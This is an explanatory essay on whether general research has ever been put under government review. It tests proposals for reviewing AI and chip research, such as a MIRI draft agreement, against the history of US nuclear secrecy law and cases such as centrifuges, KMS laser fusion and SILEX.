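# Has any technology had its general research put under review? Nuclear secrecy, other precedents, and proposals for AI and chip research

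## What would count as a precedent for reviewing general research?

A review regime is a standing procedure by which an authority decides whether people may do, publish or share a piece of research. Most scientific work is never reviewed this way on security grounds. Researchers pick their own questions, and editors decide what to print. Governments have made exceptions for knowledge they considered dangerous. The United States has done so for nuclear energy, cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers), inventions in patent applications, technology that crosses its borders and experiments on dangerous pathogens. In 2025 several writers on AI policy proposed that governments also review research on AI algorithms and on the chips that run them.

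Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until someone can do it safely. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid some research on AI training methods and chip design and monitor other work in the same areas. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made a category of nuclear information secret by default. Mark and Scher (2025) call the same law "a ready precedent" in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal challenges such measures would face.

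The objection to using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent is that it protected bomb designs, and keeping those secret is different from putting a science under review. Published descriptions of the law differ on how much it covered. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the 1954 version as covering "certain nuclear weapons information". *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the US government's powers over AI, describes it as also covering certain research on nuclear power. Reading the statute can show which description is closer. How much the answer matters depends on what a precedent would have to resemble, which requires defining some terms.

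### The terms

General research is work on the science or methods of a field rather than on the design of a particular weapon. For example, around 1940 physicists in the United States measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The result implied that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Such a measurement is general research even when the people making it have a bomb in mind, because it describes a property of an element.

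It is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Cryptography is the standard example, since the same cipher can protect both a bank transfer and a military order.

A government classifies information by legally designating it as secret, with penalties for disclosure. Information is ordinarily open until the government decides to make it secret, as CITP Blog explains. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information defined as Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it or where.

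Prepublication review means submitting a paper to an authority before it is published. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, invited cryptographers to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.

Licensing makes an activity or a product wait for official permission. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, approves an aircraft's design before a manufacturer may produce copies of it. Mark and Scher rightly separate licensing from research classification. In their scheme, a licence would govern the training of an AI model, the release of its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or the public's access to it, while classification would govern scientific findings. Many familiar regulators are therefore not precedents for reviewing research. The Food and Drug Administration decides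 whether a drug may reach patients, but not whether a pharmacologist may publish how a receptor works. Licensing does become a review of research when it applies to knowledge itself. Under the US "deemed export" rule, for example, a company must get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, as if it were shipping the technology abroad.

Funding conditions are terms that funders attach to their money. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a Cold War policy still in place, requires federal agencies to decide whether research should be classified before they award a grant for it.

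When nobody can compel researchers to hold back, any restraint has to be voluntary. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists working with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) agreed not to perform certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

### Four tests

A past regime may share some features of the MIRI draft and lack others, so each feature is a separate test of whether the regime is a precedent. The draft would cover general methods for training AI and the design of better chips. It would bind everyone in a member country, including private companies that take no public money. It would apply before the work begins and be backed by legal penalties.

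The subject test concerns how wide the restricted area is. The design of a weapon is at the narrow end. An enabling technology such as uranium enrichment is wider, because the same plant can serve a power station or a bomb. A whole field, such as cryptography, is the widest. Advocates of a halt sometimes compare restrictions of different widths. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the prohibition of chemical weapons as a precedent for banning AI research. That prohibition leaves nearly all of chemistry unrestricted, so it is a weak match on this test. The MIRI draft falls slightly short of covering a whole field, because it exempts research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

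The source test concerns whether a rule covers the government's own work, work the government pays for, or private work. A government that keeps its own laboratories' results secret is doing roughly what any employer does with a trade secret. The hard case is the researcher who has taken no public money and signed no agreement. US law can restrict that person in at least one setting. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can issue a secrecy order that forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the inventor received no federal funding. Fischer and colleagues counted 5,915 such orders in effect in 2020, though only a small share applied to private inventors.

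The stage test concerns when the authority steps in, which may be before the work, before publication or before transfer abroad. A rule that applies before publication allows the discovery but limits who hears of it, and an export rule leaves most domestic colleagues free to discuss it. Only a rule that applies before the work can prevent the discovery. The purpose of nuclear secrecy in the United States fits the later stages. A roundtable from RJISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, describes that purpose as government ownership, and monopoly, of the nuclear arsenal. The research was meant to continue among approved people. The MIRI draft would let nobody do the research it forbids, including the United States and China. A secrecy law can therefore closely match the draft in subject and still be a precedent for restricting access to research rather than stopping it.

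The last test is force, meaning what happens to someone who ignores the rule. Criminal penalties are the strongest form. Anyone who breaks a secrecy order, for example, risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Losing funding is milder, although for a university laboratory it may be almost as serious as closure. The NSA's manuscript reviews carried neither penalty. The agency had no statutory power to make outside researchers submit their papers, so it depended on their cooperation.

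A rule can meet one of these tests and fail another, as NSDD-189 does. It covers science, technology and engineering in general, and it tells agencies to consider classification before every award and periodically while the work goes on. But it applies only to research with federal funding, so it doesn't show that the government already reviews all of science. Even for federally funded work, its stated policy is that basic research should stay largely unrestricted. Fischer and colleagues put the federal share of American spending on semiconductor research and development at 4 percent, so a review tied to grants would miss nearly all of that work.

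Other rules fail in other places, as the sorting below indicates.

| Rule | Subject | Source | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Science and engineering in general | Federally funded work | Before the award, then periodically | Classification, reached through the grant |
| Secrecy orders | Any invention judged harmful to disclose, but only if it is in a patent application | Government and private | Before disclosure | Criminal law |
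| NSA manuscript review | Cryptography | Academic and private | Before publication | Voluntary |
| Deemed exports | Technologies on a control list | Government-funded and private | Before transfer to a foreign national | Compulsory licence |
| Asilomar guidelines | Certain recombinant DNA experiments | The biologists' own work | Before the work | Voluntary |

Every column contains at least one entry that resembles the MIRI draft, but no row resembles it in every column. Scher and colleagues cite Restricted Data, deemed exports, arms-export rules, secrecy orders and Asilomar side by side. Such a list can show that each component has existed somewhere, but not that anyone has combined them. Combining them may be the difficult part. For example, biologists who accept a voluntary pause on a few experiments might fight a criminal ban on the same experiments. In the talk *What Would it Take to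 Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher himself asked his audience to take the historical analogies as evidence that such things "have been done before to some extent", and warned against concluding that the treaty would be normal.

### Whether a regime existed, and whether it worked

People who argue about precedent in this area often confuse two questions. The first is whether any government has put general research under review, which researchers can answer from statutes, regulations and case files. The second is whether the review achieved its purpose. Answering that requires some idea of what would have happened without the review.

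Mark and Scher suggest that the success of Restricted Data "may be indirect". They point out that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, that nine states have them, and that no widely publicized report has put one in the hands of a non-state group. In the same paragraph, they conclude that the Act is a ready precedent. But the same facts could hold even if secrecy did very little. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large and expensive plants. Mark and Scher themselves note that the basic science was already public before the war and that the weapons required infrastructure. If scarce material was the main limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, their record supports controls on material (for AI, presumably, on chips) more than controls on papers.

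The carbon measurement is the opposite case. The physicists who made it chose not to publish it, as part of a campaign of silence that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had urged on his colleagues. German scientists also measured carbon, but they got a wrong answer and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water as a moderator and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Arvin Quist, whose history of classification Mark and Scher quote, says only that the German effort "might have been significantly different" had the American result been known. Withholding a piece of general research may therefore have had an effect, but this was not a review regime, because no authority decided what could be published. Any effect also depended on the German error, since a correct measurement would have given German scientists the result the Americans were withholding.

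Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, defines "regime" broadly enough to cover both physicists' voluntary silence and the secrecy statute. His definition, quoted in the RJISSF roundtable, includes ideas and habits as well as institutions, so long as they serve to keep some people from knowing what others know. That breadth is useful in a history of secrecy, but it is a drawback when looking for precedents. The AI proposals depend on compulsion, and what physicists did willingly in wartime does not show what companies would do under orders.

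A past regime may also have left no power that officials could now use on AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) ranks current US powers by their likely usefulness for overseeing advanced AI, with export rules and funding conditions among the promising ones and the Atomic Energy Act in a less promising group. In March 2021, Fischer and colleagues ranked a born-secret rule for AI as the least likely of the ten measures they considered, and judged it very unlikely unless national security concerns rose substantially. That condition looks a good deal less remote now. Neither ranking counts against the Act as a model for new legislation, which is how Mark and Scher use it. They argue that Congress would have to pass a law in any case.

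Finally, whether a precedent counts as a success depends on how long the secrecy needed to last. In a war, withholding a result for three years may be enough. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades, and they want the research restrictions to last that long. A regime that briefly delayed a rival and then leaked would therefore fall short of their goal, even though it would count as a success in wartime.

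## Does US nuclear secrecy law cover more than bomb designs?

American nuclear secrecy began with basic physics, before any bomb project existed. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann proved that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Experiments early in 1939 indicated that each split releases two or three more neutrons. That made a chain reaction conceivable, and many physicists saw that one might make an extremely powerful bomb.

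Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to keep such results out of print. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the plan was for physicists to keep sending papers to journals, which secured their claims to discoveries, but to ask the editors to delay publication. Most American and English physicists in the field were receptive, and the editors of the major journals agreed. The plan still failed in 1939 because Szilard's group had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and some Americans saw no need for secrecy.

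The government took little interest. At an April 1940 meeting of the federal Advisory Committee on Uranium, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. The scientists withheld the carbon measurement, which Quist links to Germany's neglect of graphite, and a paper by the Princeton physicist L. A. Turner. The paper described how neutrons in a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into plutonium, a new fissionable element. Quist thinks it might have led German scientists to a somewhat easier route to a bomb than enriching uranium.

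But the silence was incomplete. Shortly after Turner withdrew his paper, *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on the element neptunium that contained a clue to the same route. This irritated British scientists enough that their embassy lodged an official protest. The silence also revealed the secrecy to a Russian physicist, who noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals carried in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

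In June 1940, at the urging of Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, the National Research Council set up a committee to control the publication of research with military significance. Breit chaired the part that dealt with uranium. His group read papers on nuclear fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Authors could publish these papers later under the original date. This was much closer to a review regime than Szilard's campaign, because an appointed body screened papers across a whole area of physics. But no law backed the committee. By Quist's account, the physicists had also withheld the carbon paper before it was set up, so the committee wasn't responsible for any effect that had on the German programme.

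Secrecy soon hindered the people who had asked for it. Once the government took over uranium research, the civilian scientists running it adopted a rule that each person should learn only what his own task required. In December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that this rule had kept American scientists from realizing, in the autumn of 1940, that they could separate enough light uranium for bombs. Without it, he said, the country would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test this claim, but Quist adds that secretiveness by Breit and the uranium committee's chairman probably delayed the American effort significantly.

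### What Congress put under the law

The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build the bomb, imposed secrecy on employees of private companies and universities as well as on soldiers and officials. When the war ended, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep.

The first atomic energy bill came from the War Department, reached Congress in October 1945, and failed. Atomic scientists led much of the opposition, and one objection was that its security provisions were too strict. Senator McMahon's bill, introduced that December, would have restricted "related technical information" but left "basic scientific information" free. Basic information meant theoretical knowledge and the results that could be achieved, but not the processes for achieving them. One witness told the senators that in his experience basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another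 in indescribable confusion". Others testified that nobody could separate the military uses of atomic energy from the peaceful ones. Early in 1946, when members of Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. Congress dropped the distinction, and the definition of Restricted Data that became law in August 1946 has no exception for basic science.

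Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 but changed the definition only slightly. Both versions begin with "all data concerning" and then list three kinds of subject matter, shown here with the test for releasing data from the category.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Material | "the production of fissionable material" | "the production of special nuclear material" |
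| Energy | "the use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
| Test for release | Publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security | Publication would carry no "undue risk" to the common defence and security |

The weapons part of the law covers what most people think of as nuclear secrets, including how a bomb works, how to make one and how armed forces would use it.

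The material limb covers the production of "special nuclear material", which means plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium and any other material the responsible agency adds to the list. This takes in a large part of the civilian industry, because enriching uranium for a power station involves the same physics and much of the same machinery as enriching it for a bomb. The limb can also take in general research. The carbon measurement bears directly on how to build a reactor, and reactors make plutonium, so on a literal reading it is data concerning the production of fissionable material.

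The energy part of the definition covers data on running a reactor to generate electricity, even if the data have no connection with weapons. In 1946 Congress assumed that helping a country build reactors would also help it build bombs, so it restricted data on both.

Two of the three parts of the definition therefore reach beyond weapons, so Fischer and colleagues were right to include research on nuclear power. The Princeton blog's phrase about weapons information describes only the first part. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the rule that now governs the system, also uses "nuclear-weapons related information" as shorthand for Restricted Data in its preamble. That shorthand fairly describes most of what the department protects, but the definition would let it protect more.

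### How information becomes secret, and how it stops being secret

Restricted Data is born secret, meaning that information enters the category without any official putting it there. Quist traces the doctrine to an assumption that a new discovery in atomic energy might be so important to national security that the country would need to control it immediately.

The doctrine suited the circumstances of 1946 better than it suits today's. The government then controlled every stage of the work, from mining uranium ore to making the final products, and it owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, so nearly all new atomic information originated in a classified programme.

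The director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides whether a given result meets the definition. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires everyone to presume that new information within the definition is classified until the director has ruled. The director asks whether the information falls under one of the definition's three parts, and then whether its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The rule lists considerations for and against classification, including how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group get a weapon, and what the public would gain from it. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify the information. Officials also cannot classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment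 or restrain competition.

Quist, writing about an earlier version of this rule, doubts that it is consistent with the Act. If the law makes information secret automatically, the director can only recognize that it meets the definition, and cannot exempt it because the need for secrecy is doubtful. Removing it from the category requires declassification, a separate step that a different official controls. Quist's reading follows the statute more closely, but the department's practice probably keeps the statute workable. If officials did not weigh risk when deciding what enters the category, every trivial fact about reactors would be secret until somebody formally released it.

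The director cannot read every document, so most daily classification decisions rely on classification guides, which list in detail, by topic, what information is classified and at what level. When an engineer at a weapons laboratory writes a report, for example, a trained colleague called a derivative classifier checks its contents against the guide and marks it accordingly. If no guide covers a point, the classifier has no authority to decide it. The question goes up to the director, and the laboratory must protect the report as at least Secret until it is settled. The Department of Energy, or an official it has authorized, must review any document meant for the public.

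Agencies must limit the guides to people who need to know their contents. An outside researcher can read the statutory definition and the general rule but cannot look up exactly what officials treat as classified. Someone with access to Restricted Data may challenge a decision, and anyone may propose declassifying a topic, but a senior official of the same department makes the final decision in both cases.

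Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out how information stops being Restricted Data. The section still names the Atomic Energy Commission, but the commission's powers over classification have since passed to the Department of Energy. The department must continuously review Restricted Data and release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". It needs the Department of Defense's agreement to release data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, and the president decides if the two departments disagree.

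Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, though other national security secrets may be after a set time. It also stays classified even if it leaks. When secret information appears in open literature, people with access must not confirm or correct it, because a comment would show outsiders which published claims are accurate.

The wording of the release test became less strict in 1954. The 1946 version required the commission to find that publication would not adversely affect defence and security. Almost any useful fact about reactors could fail that test, since it might help somebody a little. The 1954 version allowed some risk so long as it was not undue, so officials could weigh a small danger against a large benefit. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter from the same work as Quist's, reports that officials released relatively little under the 1946 test, when the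 five commissioners also had to approve every release, and much more under the 1954 test.

The 1954 Act also let the two departments move data on the military use of weapons into a category later called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information stays classified, but the military can handle it under ordinary clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data* quotes a federal advisory board's complaint that information on old storage sites and stockpiles, some of it dating from the end of the Second World War, remains largely closed to historians because there is no systematic process for reviewing it.

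### What officials left open

Officials began releasing information before Congress had legislated. On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the work behind the bomb. Under one of the tests used to prepare the report, a fact could be included if it had no real bearing on bomb production, or if fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could have discovered it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This is a sensible standard for scientific secrecy in general, because it is based on how long secrecy would delay a capable outsider.

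In November 1945 General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked a committee under the physical chemist Richard Tolman to decide what else to release. The committee sorted the project's information into three classes. The first was basic science with little direct application to production or military use, which it recommended releasing at once. The third was military information such as production capacity and the number of bombs, which it recommended keeping secret until the threat of atomic war had really receded.

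The middle class of information bears most on general research. It included basic science that would be very valuable to other scientists but had "a direct bearing on production or military utilization", and technology important to peacetime industry. The committee wanted this information released eventually, with the date depending on how likely and how near another war seemed. Officials therefore knowingly kept some basic science secret, and they treated that as a temporary drawback. The committee thought close control of much scientific information was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the country disastrously over twenty.

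President Truman approved a guide based on this work in March 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the same policy in 1947. By 1950 the commission had reduced it to a rule that basic science should be free "except where it is directly related to weapons". When no specific rule covered a piece of information, the commission asked whether releasing it would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's.

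The 1954 Act went further because Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian reactor technology with friendly countries under his Atoms for Peace programme. The 1946 Act had already stated that free interchange of ideas is essential to scientific progress, and Congress now added industrial progress and public understanding as reasons for spreading information. From 1955 a company could also apply for an access permit to use Restricted Data in its own business, and its employees could get a limited clearance for the less sensitive material, while the information remained secret from everybody else.

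Between 1955 and 1978 the commission and its successors declassified a great deal, partly to commercialize nuclear power and partly to influence how other countries developed theirs. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, defended the policy in 1965, arguing that science "cannot for long be kept under lock and key". Quist judges that some releases went too far and gave other countries more help towards a weapon than officials had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern, but officials read the Act as making declassification permanent, so they could not reclassify the information. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to control some of this unclassified material, and in 1983 it limited that power to defence programmes. The department may now classify new findings in a subject it has already declassified, unless those findings have spread widely in open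 literature.

Officials today start from published presumptions. They presume that these subjects are unclassified:

- mathematics, chemistry, theoretical and experimental physics, engineering, materials science, biology and medicine, under the heading of basic science
- fusion by magnetic confinement
- civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except for uranium enrichment
- the physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure, including most of their alloys

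The rules presume that detailed weapon designs, the critical steps in making nuclear material and the special features of naval reactors are Restricted Data. They presume the same of the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if those properties are useful mainly for weapons. Measuring such properties is general research in form, but the results remain secret because of who would use them. The director can depart from these presumptions in a particular case, but a physicist who measured neutron absorption in carbon today would start with the presumption that the result is not Restricted Data.

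The department's last compilation of its declassification decisions runs to 169 pages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009). The department had marked the compilation for official use only and released it after the federation filed a freedom of information request.

The published presumptions may not last as long as the statute. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would make selected regulations expire unless the department extended them, for no more than five years at a time. The rule was due to take effect in July 2026 unless significant adverse comments led to its withdrawal. The department listed the nuclear classification rules among the regulations suited to an expiry date. If they ever lapsed, the statutory definition would remain in force, but scientists would lose the published list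 that shows how much of it officials apply.

### Scoring the law on the four tests

The text of US nuclear secrecy law clearly covers more than bomb designs, but officials have applied it that broadly only in part. They have controlled weapons and the production of material most tightly, and since 1945 they have tried to release most of the science. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in AI algorithms to nuclear science. If the comparison holds, the law they use as a precedent supports secrecy about how to make advanced chips better than it supports secrecy about learning algorithms in general.

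The law covers more than information produced by the US government. A private person with no government contract can create Restricted Data, and can then lose the right to possess it because they lack a security clearance. The Act even treats data about foreign nuclear programmes as Restricted Data until the Department of Energy and the head of national intelligence agree to move it to another category. In practice, though, the law reaches few private parties. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy may classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the classification. The department describes the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data as very small. The law has affected a few of these entities, which worked on centrifuges, fusion and laser enrichment.

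The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or with reason to believe that the disclosure will do so. A physicist who publishes without such intent or reason is harder to prosecute than the phrase "born secret" implies. The government has rarely had to test this, because private parties have usually complied when asked. Quist knows of only one lawsuit against a private party that refused, over an article in *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

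The Act and the MIRI draft differ most in the stage of research they control. The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people without authorization, but it does not forbid generating it, so a researcher can do the work and learn the result. The MIRI draft would forbid the research itself. In the early years the government could in effect decide which nuclear experiments took place, but that power came from owning the material many of them needed, not from the secrecy provisions.

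## What happened when private or basic research fell under nuclear secrecy?

Although nearly all American nuclear research in the first years after the war belonged to the government, secrecy restricted basic science. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, describes the period in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's documents in January 1947 but released no substantial amount of information for more than a year. Scientists in its laboratories pressed it to free basic research from secrecy entirely. Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first reactor, had already warned that without such freedom the United States "will lose its superiority in scientific pursuit".

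In August 1948 the commission opened mathematics, instrumentation and most of the physical and biological sciences to unclassified research. It kept its restrictions on work that involved fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. These restrictions effectively prohibited unclassified work on uranium (element 92), plutonium (element 94) and reactor development. During those years the United States had a legally enforceable review regime for general research.

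The regime did not bind scientists abroad. The Netherlands and Norway asked the United States for classified nuclear information in 1946 and built a joint reactor in 1951. According to Kleemans, who has studied nuclear secrecy in early Cold War Europe, their programmes advanced so far that by 1960 the United States was asking for European work to be kept secret.

At home, the commission kept companies' secret nuclear work in the 1950s under contracts or access permits that bound them to its security rules. It could therefore avoid deciding what to do about a company that made discoveries without government help. In 1960, it had to address that question because of the gas centrifuge.

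### The centrifuge companies

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors of the common American type need 2 to 4 percent, and bombs need far more. The government's plants enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. A centrifuge instead spins the gas in a fast cylinder, where the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, described a light and efficient centrifuge in a 1960 report. *Supplying enriched uranium*, a 1973 article by Abajian and Fishman, two executives of a centrifuge company, describes the report as the last unclassified publication on centrifuge technology released in the United States.

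A centrifuge plant needs only 10 to 15 percent of the power of a diffusion plant and can be much smaller, which attracted companies and worried officials. In *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, Marshall (1959), the commission's classification director, argued for secrecy because the design could give an unfriendly nation a low-energy way to separate isotopes for weapons. A 1960 study by Union Carbide, a commission contractor, concluded that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build (National Security Archive, 2012).

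In 1960 several American companies asked the commission about starting centrifuge research. It could hardly refuse, since private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and American policy was to win the world market in nuclear technology. The commission decided to extend its access permits to centrifuges. A company with a permit would follow the security rules, hand over its technical data and license its inventions to the government in return for royalties. The staff noticed that a company with no interest in government data would have no reason to apply. The final rule, in force from April 1961, therefore applied "irrespective of whether" a company wanted such data. The commission now claimed control over research that companies did with their own money and ideas.

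The companies could continue their experiments but share the results only under the commission's rules. By 1964 the commission's contractors were well ahead of the companies, and its staff proposed ending the companies' access to government centrifuge data. Under the proposal, the companies could continue alone, subject to a new regulation, Part 26, which stated openly that Restricted Data included information from people who had never taken part in a government programme. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had granted such a power, and the New York City Bar Association called the proposal unconstitutional. After five years of redrafting, the commission put Part 26 aside in January 1969 and never issued it.

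In the mid-to-late 1960s, according to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies that held permits to stop their centrifuge work, and they did. The commission did not need the regulation to end their research, but it did need their consent, because the Atomic Energy Act did not forbid them to do research. Companies that hoped for future business in a field the government controlled probably did not want to fight the request.

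About 1971 the government reversed its policy because it wanted private industry to build the next enrichment plants. It gave seven companies, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Exxon Nuclear, access to its classified enrichment technology. It still claimed authority over everyone else's enrichment research. In 1972 the commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once a process had been shown to work, so that it could advise on classification, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists.

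### KMS Industries and laser fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In laser fusion, short pulses of light compress and heat a tiny pellet of heavy hydrogen until its nuclei join. Some of the same physics governs a hydrogen bomb, but laser fusion research can be aimed at generating electricity.

Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, came back from a Soviet fusion conference in 1968 excited about lasers. The Atomic Energy Commission had asked him to go, but it wasn't interested in his ideas, according to Scienceline, drawing on Alex Wellerstein. Brueckner did theoretical studies with Defense Department money instead. When his computer simulations looked promising, he turned to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor who had founded KMS Industries in Michigan. In an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner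 recalled that once Siegel realized what they were seeing, he went to the commission's headquarters and told its director of classification.

KMS consulted the commission in late 1969. The commission regarded the company's results as born secret because the research might help in designing thermonuclear weapons. Part 26 would have provided a procedure for the case, but the commission had just abandoned that proposal. It used a "no-cost" contract instead, under which a company receives no money but becomes legally bound to protect information. In 1967 the commission's own lawyers had advised against governing private research this way. They argued that government normally acts through rules that treat everyone alike, and that "control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing."

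In July 1970 Brueckner applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets. The government classified the application as Restricted Data, and the patent office put it under a secrecy order that October. KMS kept experimenting, and in May 1974, five months before the secrecy order on the pellets ended, it announced that it had imploded pellets with a laser and observed what it believed to be neutrons from fusion. Physics Today reported the announcement in *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974).

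When the order ended, the patent office rejected Brueckner's claims, saying the pellet was useful only in an atomic weapon. A court reversed that decision in June 1980, almost ten years after he applied. The Department of Energy supported him, arguing that Congress had meant to allow patents on the civilian uses of such inventions.

By then the private effort had become part of the government's programme. KMS worked under federal contracts from 1976. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the company had met the contracts' requirements and made unique contributions to manufacturing targets. Large lasers are expensive, so KMS might have joined the government's programme even without secrecy.

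The KMS case is better evidence about general research than the centrifuge case, because KMS worked on the physics of a possible civilian energy source as well as on hardware. But its chief scientist, Brueckner, had worked at Los Alamos and held government contracts, including a classified one, so officials could suspect that some of what he brought to the company had come from classified work.

### SILEX

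Two Australian scientists, Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, developed SILEX ("separation of isotopes by laser excitation"), and the Australian company Silex Systems had been working on it since 1992. The process uses laser light at a wavelength near 16 micrometres to excite uranium hexafluoride molecules that contain uranium-235. Laser Focus World's *Silex uranium-enrichment scheme may not be mature enough for practical use* notes that few other details are public, and that Los Alamos had explored the concept decades earlier, before the Department of Energy chose a different laser method.

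USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the right to evaluate and develop the process in 1996. The United States and Australia signed an agreement in May 2000 to allow its possible use in the United States. In June 2001, the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that the secretary of energy had classified certain privately generated information about it. The notice does not identify the information. Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* states that the Australian government also classified the technology, so the inventors could not have avoided the restriction by keeping the work in Australia.

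Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the SILEX decision the first of its kind in over twenty years and "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech". The newsletter later described SILEX as the only such case ever, but had to correct itself. A former head of classification at the Department of Energy recalled that some KMS technology had also been classified, and the head at the time remembered another case involving laser enrichment. He added that officials had long approached private researchers whose work they thought needed review.

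Classification did not stop SILEX, whose developers could continue under both governments' security rules and later licensed the process to General Electric. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then licensed a joint venture of General Electric and Hitachi to build a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina. In 2016 the venture that now holds the project agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Department of Energy, as feedstock for a possible plant in Kentucky.

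A company already wants to keep a valuable process from its competitors, so government secrecy may burden it less than it would a university scientist whose career depends on publishing. SILEX is therefore weak evidence that researchers in general would tolerate such controls. The SILEX and centrifuge decisions also each concerned a particular way of making bomb material, and neither closed the wider study of lasers or rotating machinery.

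### Did secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed it. Secrecy about the design had therefore failed against the most important rival before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The theft probably saved Soviet scientists time and spared them some mistakes, but they still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel.

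The American government had also disclosed much itself. The Smyth Report revealed that both enriched uranium and plutonium could fuel a bomb and described the main methods of making them, which spared other countries the work of finding out which routes were worth trying. The report left out the technical specifications and did not mention implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives that made the Nagasaki bomb work. Even the basic physical properties of the heaviest elements stayed secret. A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that the government deliberately released the less valuable part. In any case, the bombings had already disclosed the most useful fact, that such a weapon worked.

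By the 1960s officials wanted to know how much protection the remaining secrets gave. In the spring of 1964 the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever unknown country might get the bomb next. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records.

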